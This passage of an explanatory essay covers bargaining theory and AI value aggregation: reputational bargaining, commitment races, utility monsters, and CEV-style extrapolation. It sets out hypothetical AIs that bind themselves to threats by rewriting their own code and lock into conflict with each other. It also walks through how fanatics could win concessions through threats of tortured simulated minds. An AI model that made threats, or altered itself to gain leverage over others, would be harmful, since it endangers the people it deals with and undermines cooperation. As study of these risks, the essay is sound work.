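The 0.58 is what a flexible Ana expects when she pretends to be obstinate. If she really were obstinate, she would expect about 0.579, because she couldn't give up even when it was clear that Ben was obstinate too. If each has a 10% chance of being obstinate, a flexible person expects 0.40 and an obstinate one expects 0.387. As long as nobody can tell the difference, becoming obstinate is slightly worse for Ana than pretending to be.

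Ben's belief that she might be obstinate helps her. If he bases that belief on people like her, the obstinate members of her group help every flexible one. If each side had a 1% reputation for obstinacy, she would expect 0.40, and raising the share of truly obstinate people in her group to 10% would increase that by 0.18. One more convert hardly changes that share, so here too a movement has more to gain than an individual.

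Shinsuke Kambe studied a version even closer to adopting values. In his model, as Abreu and Gul describe it, people freely choose their opening demands, and each then has some chance of becoming irrationally attached to their demand. This resembles someone who adopts a position for advantage and ends up believing in it.

### When obstinacy is rare on both sides

Abreu and Gul also let people choose which of many obstinate demands to imitate. As the chance of obstinacy shrinks on both sides at a similar rate, the delay disappears and Ana's share approaches

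$$\frac{r_B}{r_A+r_B}$$

If she discounts at 5% and Ben at 10%, she gets two-thirds of the budget. If they are equally patient, each gets half, as they would under the Nash solution with linear utilities. Anyone who demands much more than this has to give in almost immediately, so flexible people choose demands that are nearly compatible from the start.

This result requires frequent offers, low and comparable chances of obstinacy on the two sides, and a rich enough set of demands to imitate, according to *Lecture 7* (Pei, 2023), a set of teaching slides on the model. The last condition matters because if the two sides are equally patient and the only demand either can imitate is 0.6 of the budget, a fifth of the budget is still lost, no matter how rare obstinacy is.

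The condition that the chances are comparable matters even more. If Ben's chance of being obstinate shrinks to zero while Ana's stays fixed, she gets the most that any obstinate person like her would demand. So settlements might still be fair if every side has a few stubborn people, but they would not be if only one side does.

### When stubborn people choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types don't choose their demands. People who took a hard line for a reason would presumably think about how much to demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets stubborn people choose their opening demand, knowing they can't back down from it. Both sides announce their demands simultaneously.

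In one of her examples, half of all people are stubborn. In equilibrium, the stubborn ones demand only a third of the budget and the flexible ones demand four-fifths. When a flexible person meets a stubborn one, the flexible person concedes at once and gets two-thirds. Two stubborn people agree immediately and get half each on average. Delay happens only when two flexible people meet. Overall, a stubborn person can expect about 42% of the budget and a flexible person about 43%.

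In every equilibrium of Sanktjohanser's model in which demands reveal who is stubborn, stubborn people demand less than flexible people do. They risk more by demanding too much, because they can't back down as a flexible person can, and two stubborn people who both demand too much get nothing.

There are other equilibria in which both kinds of people make the same demands. With a 10% chance of stubbornness, for instance, everyone might demand either a third or four-fifths of the budget at random, with the stubborn choosing four-fifths 77% of the time and the flexible 62%. The expected payoff is then 0.371 for the flexible and 0.362 for the stubborn. When stubbornness is very rare, the equal expected payoffs can be almost anything between nothing and half the budget. When nearly everyone is stubborn, people either agree on an equal split or get next to nothing.

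This undoes much of Abreu and Gul's sharp prediction, but it relies on a strong assumption. It allows so many outcomes only if bargainers are certain that anyone who makes particular unexpected demands is flexible, and so refuse to give in. If they always allow some chance that the person is stubborn, the only symmetric equilibrium in which stubborn and flexible people make the same demands is an equal split. Bargainers also end up with an equal split if stubbornness is very rare but a few stubborn people always insist on exactly half.

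Stubbornness may not be very rare in practice. Sanktjohanser points to a study by Backus and colleagues of haggling on eBay, in which a significant share of negotiations dragged on and then failed. That is hard to explain with models in which almost no one is stubborn.

### Calling in an arbiter

Bluffing becomes riskier if someone can check the bluff. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add a court or arbiter who can see whether a claim is justified. People with justified claims behave like Abreu and Gul's obstinate types, but also threaten to call the arbiter whenever they get the chance. Those with unjustified claims can make the same threat as a bluff, and the other side must then give in or let the arbiter decide.

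The power to threaten arbitration can help the person who has it, because a bluff may frighten the other side into conceding. But it also gives the other side a way to judge the claim. If people with justified claims usually go to the arbiter, each month that Ana doesn't go suggests that her claim is weak. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the power can benefit a bluffer only if they start with a middling reputation, and that it may never do so if challenging is expensive.

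When justified claims are rare on both sides, the power to call an arbiter never helps a bluffer and can hurt. If opportunities to call the arbiter arise at a higher rate than the bluffer's discount rate, the bluffer does as badly as if they discounted the future at that higher rate. Suppose Ana and Ben both discount at 5% a year, and only Ana can call the arbiter, with opportunities arising at a rate of 10% a year. If Ana's claim is unjustified, she would end up with about a third of the budget instead of half.

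### A laboratory test

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory, in a paper also called *Bargaining and Reputation*. The experimenters included obstinate players with fixed demands among the parties their subjects bargained with.

The subjects imitated the obstinate players, as the theory predicts. Some instead opened with a demand that accommodated the obstinate demand. For example, a player who expects to face a demand for 60% might ask for only 40%. But the subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory allows, and they took longer to agree.

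So people seem to grasp the advantage of appearing obstinate without much help, and then to overdo it. In the model, delay already eats up a fifth of the budget when both sides have the same reputation. Longer disputes would eat up more. The experimenters concluded that the model is most useful where the source of the obstinacy is well established. That was true in their laboratory by design, but it is less clear that it would be true of whole populations with competing moral views. (Other experiments, without built-in obstinate players, test whether hard lines pay among ordinary negotiators.)

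### If an AI runs the bargain

In the war of attrition, bargainers give in because waiting hurts them. But an AI could simulate a thousand years of haggling in a moment, so nobody would have to wait. If Ana and Ben both merely became half as impatient, the dispute would last twice as long and their expected shares would stay the same. If delay did them no harm at all, neither would have any reason to give in. The AI's designers would then have to make delay harmful, for example by adding a chance in each simulated round that talks break down for good, and this would again reward stubbornness.

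An AI that used the Nash solution would avoid the war of attrition. To represent an obstinate Ana, it would need a utility function such as one that is 1 for any share of 0.6 or more and 0 for any smaller share or no deal. Ben's utility is linear. The Nash solution is then a lottery in which Ana gets 0.6 with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. Her average share is half, so by her old linear values she gains nothing from being obstinate.

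The result changes if she comes to see falling short as a betrayal and would rather have no deal. Suppose she dislikes agreeing to less than 0.6 at least half as much as she likes getting 0.6. The AI then gives her 0.6 for certain, because the lottery has become too unpleasant for her. This fits Armstrong's finding that the winning lie is to claim that other outcomes are worse than no deal. Under the Nash formula, an inflexible demand gains nothing unless the person making it also prefers no deal to a compromise.

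Third, the AI might simulate a real negotiation in which both it and the simulated people can see who is truly obstinate. Pretending to be obstinate is then useless, so two flexible people can split the budget equally. But a flexible person who meets an obstinate one knows that holding out is pointless and immediately accepts 0.4, while two obstinate people get nothing.

Suppose the AI pairs people at random, and a fraction $p$ of them are obstinate. An obstinate person does better than a flexible one if

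$$0.6(1-p) > 0.5(1-p)+0.4p$$

which holds as long as fewer than a fifth of people are obstinate. When obstinacy was hidden, it was slightly worse to be obstinate than to pretend. Now that everyone can see it, it is worth having until it becomes common. If people kept adopting it until it no longer paid, a fifth of them would be obstinate and everyone would expect 0.48, only a little less than the 0.5 they could have had. With demands of 0.9 instead of 0.6, obstinacy would go on paying until four-fifths of people had adopted it, and everyone would then expect 0.18.

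This calculation assumes that the AI honors every commitment it finds and that flexible people always give in to committed ones. It also assumes that the commitments survive any reflection the AI puts people through before bargaining.

### The race to commit first

If visible commitments win concessions, it helps to make one before the other side does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, provided the other driver sees it. If both do this at the same time, they crash.

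Kokotajlo writes about agents, including future AIs, that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will themselves yield to any credible threat. An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of another's commitment while it still has a choice to make, so the order isn't strictly a matter of clock time.

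Kokotajlo argues that when others can observe an agent's thoughts, the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought for long, which makes its commitments worse. He imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

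The gap between two such standards can be small. In the earlier budget example, the Nash solution gave two-thirds to the person with linear utility, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave about 38% to the person with square-root utility. If each insisted on the formula that favored them, their demands would total about 105% of the budget and they would get nothing, even though both would think they were asking only for what was fair.

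People don't usually make threats or start costly fights over 5% of a budget, and one objection to Kokotajlo is that such conflicts are fairly rare in human society. He replies that an AI could commit itself to a threat far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and might care less about its reputation. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He suggests it was fortunate that she couldn't make the threat binding.

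People can't rewrite their own convictions overnight, but a movement could raise children to regard compromise as betrayal, and that belief would be hard to undo once they had grown up. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), which deals with AIs that bargain with each other, explicitly counts changes to an agent's values as commitments.

Even sophisticated parties may not be able to avoid a crash by making their commitments conditional. Ben could find out what Ana has committed to before committing himself, or he could resolve to lower his demand if it clashed with hers. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up by DiGiovanni, explains why neither is safe for him. If Ben looks first, he is probably looking in order to adapt, so Ana has a reason to commit in advance to demanding more from anyone who looks. She has the same reason to demand more from anyone who has resolved to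 back down. Ben can foresee this, so he may prefer to commit blindly and risk a clash.

He could even cut himself off from news about Ana's commitments to show her that she can't influence him, though she might do the same. DiGiovanni argues that two parties can clash even if they are clever and able to make credible promises, but he doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or even rational. It might help if the parties reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's, but he sees no strong reason to expect that much similarity.

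The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AIs, published an agenda in 2026 for studying "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that would leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. One example is a change that makes a failed negotiation less destructive without shifting anyone's bargaining power. The group warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule such changes out.

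The damage from a clash in a value bargain depends on how the two sides have come to feel about losing. Suppose Ana and Ben each now care only about getting at least 0.6, and an AI applies the Nash solution. If they see falling short as worthless but not bad, the AI can toss a coin and give the winner 0.6 and the loser 0.4. By their old values, this is worth an average of 0.5 to each, the same as an honest split. But if each dislikes falling short at least as much as they like winning, no lottery is better for both than no deal.

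For demands of up to two-thirds, Ana's hatred of compromise can be strong enough to win her full demand from a flexible Ben and still mild enough for the coin toss to remain possible against an obstinate one. For larger demands, any hatred strong enough to win the full demand from a flexible opponent would also leave two such people with no deal when they met.

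## Utility monsters, unbounded values and the wish to harm

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total utility. The monster gains far more utility from any sacrifice than people lose by making it, so utilitarians seem obliged to give the monster everything they have.

An AI that maximizes total utility faces the same problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and a monster share a budget, and each one's utility is linear in their share. The whole budget is worth 1 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 1,000 to the monster. An equal split produces a total utility of 334, while giving the monster everything produces 1,000. Moving 1% of the budget from Ana or Ben to the monster lowers that person's utility by 0.01 and raises the monster's by 10, so the AI keeps moving it until Ana and Ben have nothing.

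If no deal is worth 0 to everyone, the Nash solution instead maximizes

$$a \times b \times 1000m$$

where $a$, $b$ and $m$ are the three shares. The 1,000 multiplies the score of every possible division equally, so it has no effect on which division scores highest. Each party gets a third. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the formula to settle conflicts between moral theories instead of people, and one attraction for them is that it doesn't require a common scale.

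Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that normalizations that give everyone an equal say would also rule out most monsters of this kind. But under such normalizations, a digital thermostat might count as much as a human mind, and strong emotion would get no extra weight. If an AI did give it extra weight, people would have a reason to make their own emotions stronger.

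### Digital minds

Utility monsters may become real. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people could one day build "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, or feel intense pleasure without ever getting bored.

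A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to conflate one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. The difference matters in a Nash bargain, where the number of minds affects the outcome but how much any one mind outweighs a human does not. Suppose the monster makes 97 copies of itself and the AI gives each copy a place in the bargain. There are now 100 parties, so Ana and Ben get 1% each, and the monster and its copies share the other 98%.

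Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Similarly, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash formula uses each party's weight as an exponent, so dividing that weight among identical copies leaves the result unchanged.

Even a single super-beneficiary might end up with nearly all the resources, because humans are easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of future resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Advanced technology could make the total so vast that ordinary people might find their share at least 90% as good as having everything. A utility function that raises resources to the power of about 0.011 fits that 90% figure. In a Nash bargain with one party whose utility is linear, humanity would then get about 1.1% of the resources, which it would find 95% as good as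 having everything. The other party would get almost 99%, whatever the scale of its utility, because it values each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

### When fanatics are cheap to buy off

Someone has unbounded values if, however good an outcome is, another could be any number of times better. For example, if Clara values a future in proportion to the number of happy lives in it, she would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion lives to the certainty of 100,000. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of vast outcomes override everything else.

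Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory that killing any insect is as bad as killing a human. This theory could dominate the decisions of someone who maximizes expected value, even if they thought it almost certainly false. Adding up people's utilities could give Clara similar dominance over her neighbours.

In a bargain, though, fanaticism can be a weakness. Suppose Ben and Clara have to divide a disused site and a stock of ordinary goods. At first, each values the site at 1 and all the goods at 10, so the Nash solution gives each of them a share worth 5.5. Then Clara becomes convinced that a laboratory on the site would slightly reduce the chance of human extinction, so she now values the site at 1,000. The Nash solution now gives her the site and Ben all the goods.

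Clara gets 1,000 out of a possible 1,010 by her new values, but only 1 instead of 5.5 by her old ones. If she had become fanatical about the ordinary goods, she would have got 55% of them, and Ben would have got the rest and the site. That is worth 5.5 by her old values, so she would have gained nothing.

A sincere fanatic may still welcome this kind of trade. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. If someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the utilitarian delegates could concede most issues to the egoists in return for some spending on existential-risk research.

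Such trades require settling several issues together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two moral theories give different answers on whether to kill one person to save two, and on whether to spend a million dollars on the homeless or on reducing extinction risk. Each theory places most of its weight on a different issue. Applying the Nash formula to each issue separately gives a coin toss on each, which scores an average of 0 under both theories on scales from −10 to 10. Applying it to both issues together follows each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight, and the result scores 9 under both.

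### Leverage from a terrible outcome

Bostrom's delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The pretence is meant to stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a version that really holds the lottery. In either version, delegates who can't reach a deal expect the wishes of one randomly chosen member to prevail, so their disagreement point is random dictatorship.

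When Bostrom published the idea, Yudkowsky commented that the delegates mustn't negotiate quite like real agents, and in particular that none should threaten an extremely negative policy to gain leverage over the others. Arbital's entry on CEV later suggested a similar parliament for weighing people's extrapolated wishes.

A rule against threats would not be enough, according to Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In his thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. Their delegates really do intend to vote for that punishment, because the fanatics want it, but they would prefer a large chance of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one. The heretics' delegates fear even that small chance, so they agree to vote for the lesser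 punishment.

The lesser punishment could itself be horrific. Cederborg imagines the AI creating a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designing them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torturing them. The heretics' delegates would still accept this if the AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note in Arbital. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from random dictatorship, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −100, as in his example of the 1% who want hell for everyone else, then random dictatorship is worth this much to the other 99%:

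$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

They value an empty future at 0, so they would rather give the 1% every resource than fail to reach a deal, as long as the 1% used the resources for themselves and harmed nobody.

More generally, if a fraction $p$ of people want hell, their wish cancels out everyone else's wish for heaven once hell is $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as heaven is good. For a minority of 1%, hell must be 99 times as bad. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a smaller example with five people, some cake and a spanking. If one of the five is a sadist, the spanking need only be four times as bad as the cake is good.

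### How much the minority would get

The figure of −0.01 is the limit of what the majority would accept. A minority that could make a final offer might push them all the way to it, but the Nash solution would usually be less generous. Suppose the 1% value the future at 1 if they can create hell for everyone else, at 0.9 if they merely get all the resources for themselves, and at 0 if the others get everything. Each person counts equally, and a person's utility is proportional to the share of resources their side gets. The minority's share then depends on how bad the hell is:

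| What the 1% would do if picked | Value of random dictatorship to the others | Share of resources the 1% get |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, harm nobody | 0.99 | 1% |
| Create a hell worth −100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| Create a hell worth −1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| Create a hell worth −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figures, the wish to harm roughly doubles the minority's share under this formula. The minority would get everything only if the hell were about a hundred times worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition under which a party with very little weight gets its way completely. If its weight is 1%, the others must stand to lose roughly 99 times as much if bargaining breaks down as they would by conceding.

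That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only limit on the punishment in Cederborg's example is what a clever AI can think of. Hell may also outweigh heaven for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. They add that people could design digital minds to feel pleasures as intense as the worst torments. It would be harder to extract concessions from a population of such minds by threatening them.

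The fanatics may be less far-fetched than they seem. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg writes that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture has kept reappearing throughout human history. He thinks it can come from a genuine attempt to do good. It remains an open question whether the belief would survive extrapolation.

### Power to destroy

Leverage through harm doesn't depend on random dictatorship. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, consider a union that negotiates with a firm's managers over wages and hours. The union can rule out the managers' favorite deals by neglecting the machines, and the managers can rule out the union's favorite deals by gradually switching to different technology. Neither side has to hurt itself to do this, and neither changes what happens if talks fail for good.

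In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the two sides take turns. On each turn, one side can remove a small area from the set of possible utility pairs and propose one of the remaining pairs. The other side accepts or takes its own turn. If both sides value a budget linearly, each side's share is proportional to how much it can destroy per turn. For example, if Ana can destroy three times as much as Ben, she gets three-quarters of the budget. Changing the ratio of destructive power can move the result across the whole range of Pareto-efficient outcomes.

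Neither side destroys anything in this model, because each knows what the other could do and they agree in the first round. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some destruction if the two sides were unsure of each other's power, and suggest that strikes may partly be a way of finding out. An AI that could assess everyone accurately would remove that uncertainty, so a destructive party could get a better deal from the AI without harming anyone.

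In a simulated bargain, people have only as much destructive power as the rules give them. Random dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of getting all of it. The fanatics in Cederborg's example have no more of this power than anyone else, but only they want to use it.

### If people could acquire the wish

An AI that could read minds would detect a bluff, but people who made themselves want harm to happen would no longer be bluffing. They might also end up better off by the standards of their old values, because a successful bargain would give them more resources without the harm taking place.

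Suppose Ana and Ben share a budget and random dictatorship is the disagreement point. With ordinary linear values, each gets half. If Ana comes to want Ben in a hell worth −100 to him, his disagreement point falls to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$$

If she values the whole budget at 0.9 and Ben's hell at 1, as the minority did, the Nash solution gives her the whole budget. Ben gets nothing, which is much better for him than a coin toss between heaven and hell.

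Ben has the same option. If he also comes to want Ana in hell, both disagreement points are −49.5, and the solution again gives each of them half. Each gets a larger share by acquiring the wish, whatever the other does. Once both have acquired it, neither has gained anything by their old values, and a failure to agree has become far more dangerous, because the AI would then hold the lottery and one of them would end up in hell.

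## Whether idealizing a person's values would remove commitments made for advantage

So far, the AI's formula has used Ana's adopted values directly. Under CEV, the AI would extrapolate them first, and a calmer, better-informed Ana might not want Ben in hell or despise small shares of land. If most people are like that, adopting extreme values is wasted effort, because the AI would undo the change before the bargain began.

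### The argument from self-knowledge

People often want one thing as a means to another, and lose interest in it once they see that it doesn't help. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond, and he stops wanting box A when he learns that the diamond is in box B. Someone who adopts a hatred of compromise to win a larger share seems similar. The hatred is a means to a larger share, and a person who saw that clearly would feel no loyalty to it.

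Extrapolation in CEV is supposed to provide this kind of clarity. Arbital's entry describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change their mind. If someone had hardened their values before a bargain, a similar printout would show that they had calculated how doing so would affect their share.

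The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that a preference should rest on features of the thing preferred, since otherwise it is hard to see why satisfying it should matter to anyone. MacIntosh quotes this objection and tries to answer it in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992). The objection applies well to someone who starts rejecting half a stretch of land after hearing that an AI will divide it, because the half is no worse than it was before.

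### Extrapolating a zealot step by step

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide some land, and each values it in proportion to how much they get. The Nash solution gives them half each. Ana wants to keep her part wild. She hears that an AI will divide the land by a bargain among extrapolated values, so she joins a movement that regards accepting less than 60% as a betrayal of the animals. After some years she sincerely feels this way, and would dislike accepting less as much as she would like getting 60%. If the AI used her values as they now are, and Ben was still flexible, she would get 60%.

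The extrapolation first corrects Ana's factual beliefs. The movement teaches that most species would die out on anything less than 60% of the land, but half the land would do nearly as well. Once Ana knows this, she loses at least part of her hatred. Extremism that depends on a false belief is therefore a poor way to gain leverage if an AI will correct the belief. Even MacIntosh, who defends changing one's preferences for advantage, thinks it irrational to believe something for money, because beliefs should follow the evidence.

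If some of Ana's hatred of falling short survives because she also feels that haggling over living things is shameful, the AI then adds arguments. In another of Arbital's examples, a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might persuade someone to give up a feud with the Capulets. A similar talk with Ana would explain that if Ben's side comes to hate falling short as much as she does, there will be no deal and neither will get any land. Ana may find this persuasive, or she may answer that Ben hasn't taken such a position.

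Next, the AI helps Ana understand herself. It shows her the evening when she worked out that people who hated compromise would get more, and picked the movement for that reason. If she had been telling herself that she joined out of love for animals, this would be as unwelcome as the printout in the green-shoes case. She might come to see her hatred as a bargaining tactic that she had started to believe in. If so, she would go back to wanting land in the ordinary way, and the AI would give her half.

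That ending depends on Ana having deceived herself. The campaigner against green shoes wants to act out of kindness and finds out that they haven't, so the discovery counts against the campaign by their own standards. An Ana who knowingly joined the movement for advantage, and remembers doing so, has nothing to discover. Her daughter, who grew up in the movement, never calculated anything, so the printout of her mind would trace her values to her upbringing.

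Besides understanding herself better, the idealized Ana knows, by Arbital's definition, everything the AI knows, which presumably includes what it will do with her answer. She may have recovered her old wish for land, but she can also see that the hatred is worth a tenth of the land. She can look up what Ben wants, which the real Ana had to guess years ahead.

Under the same definition, idealized people are better able to modify themselves. Someone who had never joined any movement might find, once idealized, that they could make themselves hate compromise and that doing so would give them an advantage. Extrapolation could then produce strategic values in people who started without any.

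### Keeping a commitment because it pays

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) argues that it can be rational to honor a commitment even when breaking it would be better from then on. In its example, two farmers, here called Ana and Ben, would both do better by harvesting together. Ana's crops ripen first, and Ben will help her only if he believes that she will help him a week later. He is good at telling whether she intends to. But Ana is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her own harvest is in, she gains nothing by helping him. If she always does whatever has the best consequences from that moment on, she won't help, and because Ben knows this, they each harvest alone.

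Gauthier thinks a way of deliberating should be judged by its whole effect on a person's life, including the opportunities it opens up. Someone whose way of deliberating lets them promise sincerely gets help with the harvest. So if Ana is rational, she promises to help Ben and then helps him.

He applies the same reasoning to a puzzle of Kavka's that closely resembles Ana's position under CEV. A wealthy donor who is very good at discerning intentions will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if they intend at that moment to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but the payment doesn't depend on whether they drink it. An AI that extrapolated Ana's values before a bargain would be like the donor, since it would reward the values she had at the time even if she softened them later.

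Kavka thought that a rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin, because in the morning there would be no reason to drink it. Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink it. He argues that if there were no other way to convince the donor, it would make sense to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight. Simply deciding to drink it would earn the same money with less discomfort.

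Gauthier's rational person might not keep Ana's hatred of compromise, because he thinks a commitment is worth honoring only if the person expects to end up better off than if they had never made one. The farmer's promise meets this condition, because she would rather have help and return it than harvest alone. Threats normally don't. Suppose Ana threatens to let a lane she shares with Ben fall into ruin if he stops helping to maintain it, although she would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If Ben stops and she carries out the threat, she ends up worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier concludes that carrying it out would be irrational, and that a rational person who knew this couldn't sincerely make the threat. He admits that this would be somewhat embarrassing for him, since he had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence.

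Ana's refusal to accept less than 60% resembles the threat. If Ben turns out to be just as stubborn, she gets no land, though she would have got 40% by being flexible. An idealized Ana who applied Gauthier's condition would therefore give up her demand in that case, and she would know beforehand that she would. But the condition applies to one threat at a time, and a standing policy of making threats might leave her better off overall despite the occasional disaster.

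Gauthier's example of the farmer is also a problem for the argument from self-knowledge. Many people are reliable partly because they have learned that being reliable benefits them. If extrapolation removed every commitment adopted for advantage, the idealized farmer would leave for Florida without helping Ben.

### Useful to have, irrational to act on

Parfit (2001) objects in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the second's only defense is to become someone who ignores threats. This works until the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Acting on the disposition to ignore threats would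 then be fatal.

Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat. He later changed his view so that people needn't stick to a disposition that has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then added to the example that the disposition had already saved the person's life once, which made it worth having overall, so the revised view still seems to recommend dying over a coconut. Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is making one's life go better, but he rejects this version too.

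Ana's hatred would pass even that narrow test, because the AI extrapolates her values before the bargain, when the hatred is still useful. If Ben is flexible, the AI gives her 60%, and she never has to turn down half the land and go home with nothing. Parfit agrees that self-interest can recommend acquiring such a disposition. He objects to acting on it, which Ana may never need to do.

He does distinguish between evidence that a belief is true and reasons that only show it would be useful to hold. The AI's designers could extend this distinction to values and let extrapolation change them only in response to reasons about the things valued. An idealized Ana could then change her mind because of what she learned about wildlife, but she couldn't come to hate compromise because the hatred would win land for her. That rule would stop new strategic values from forming during the extrapolation.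 Its effect on a hatred Ana already had when the extrapolation began is less clear.

### When the means becomes an end

Unlike Gauthier, MacIntosh holds that a rational action must always serve the preferences a person has at the time. But he thinks that when being committed to doing something would benefit them, a rational person should change their preferences so that they really want to do it.

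His main example is nuclear deterrence. A country that wants to minimize harm will be attacked unless it would really retaliate, yet retaliating would only add to the harm. In his illustration, being willing to retaliate has a 99% chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 1% chance of resulting in 100, for an expected net reduction of about 98. Not retaliating would prevent only 50. A country that wants to minimize harm therefore has reason to acquire a wish to retaliate.

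MacIntosh considers the objection that the country should drop this wish to retaliate once deterrence has failed, because the wish was only a means to deterrence. He replies that this confuses the reason for acquiring a preference with what the preference is for. If the country's leaders wanted retaliation only to prevent attacks, they would have no reason to retaliate after one, but they now want it for its own sake. They also have no reason to regret the change, because they judge it by their current values.

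He thinks something similar happens to teenagers. A boy wants acceptance and finds that he will get it only if he becomes "cool", which means he no longer depends on others' approval. If he manages this, reminding him why he started won't necessarily make him care about approval again.

Ana could likewise accept everything the AI tells her about how she came to hate compromise. She might even be glad she made her calculation that evening, because otherwise she would still be willing to betray the animals. Her case differs from Fred's because he never came to love the box.

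Her hatred can therefore survive whether she judges it by her old values, because it gains her a tenth of the land, or by her new ones, because giving it up would be a betrayal. The argument from self-knowledge works best if she also cares about something else, such as dealing honestly with Ben. Plenty of people do, but I see no reason to think that a movement would leave such scruples intact.

Kavka called a change like Ana's a corruption, even if the person no longer sees it that way. MacIntosh asks by what standard it is corrupt, given that the old values gave the person reason to make it. This is a fair reply to the charge that Ana has been irrational, but it doesn't address Ben's complaint, which would be that she changed her values to get his land.

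MacIntosh also recommends changing one's preferences as little as possible. The country should want to retaliate only against attackers whom its willingness to retaliate would have deterred. By the same logic, Ana should hate compromising only with people who would have given way, and be happy to accept 40% of the land when facing someone as stubborn as herself. An idealized person with full control over their own mind might well choose this narrower preference. It would look odd, since Ana would find half the land unbearable in one case and less than half acceptable in the other. MacIntosh considers this coherent because the circumstances differ, but an AI might still take such a convenient preference as a sign that she adopted it for leverage.

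### Choosing the policy that was best in advance

Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best beforehand, even after learning that it does no good in the case at hand. The usual example is a traveler stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict what people will do offers a lift to town only to people who will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveler gains nothing by paying, but an updateless traveler pays anyway because people with that policy get out of the desert.

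An idealized Ana who reasoned like this wouldn't have needed to join the movement. She could hold out for 60% because the AI gives more land to people whose idealized selves would hold out. Telling her that the demand no longer serves any purpose wouldn't persuade her to drop it, just as the same kind of argument wouldn't persuade the traveler.

The best policy depends on how far back she goes to choose it. Suppose she goes back to just before she would have joined the movement, when she knows that she is Ana and wants land. Holding out is then the better policy as long as fewer than a fifth of the people she might face are equally stubborn, as in the earlier calculation. Now suppose she goes back further, to a point where she could turn out to be either Ana or Ben. If only one of them holds out, a tenth of the land merely moves from one to the other, and if both do, neither gets any. The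 best policy from that point of view is for neither to hold out.

Unlike puzzles about stranded travelers, people's lives don't come with a stated starting point, so the designers would have to choose one for Ana. Their choice could determine whether her idealized self was a hardliner or a conciliator.

### Where reflection starts and who can refuse it

A comment on *CEV-inspired models* proposes leaving such choices to the extrapolation itself. A rough first version, CEV-0, would answer questions about how the next version should work, including what to do about people who change their own preferences to game the system. Its answers would define CEV-1, which would answer the same questions for the version after it. The commenter acknowledged that this process might settle on a stable answer, alternate between answers, or move toward something absurd. It might also settle on different answers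 depending on the first version, in which case cultures and interest groups would all push for the first version that suited them, gaming the starting point as well as the bargain.

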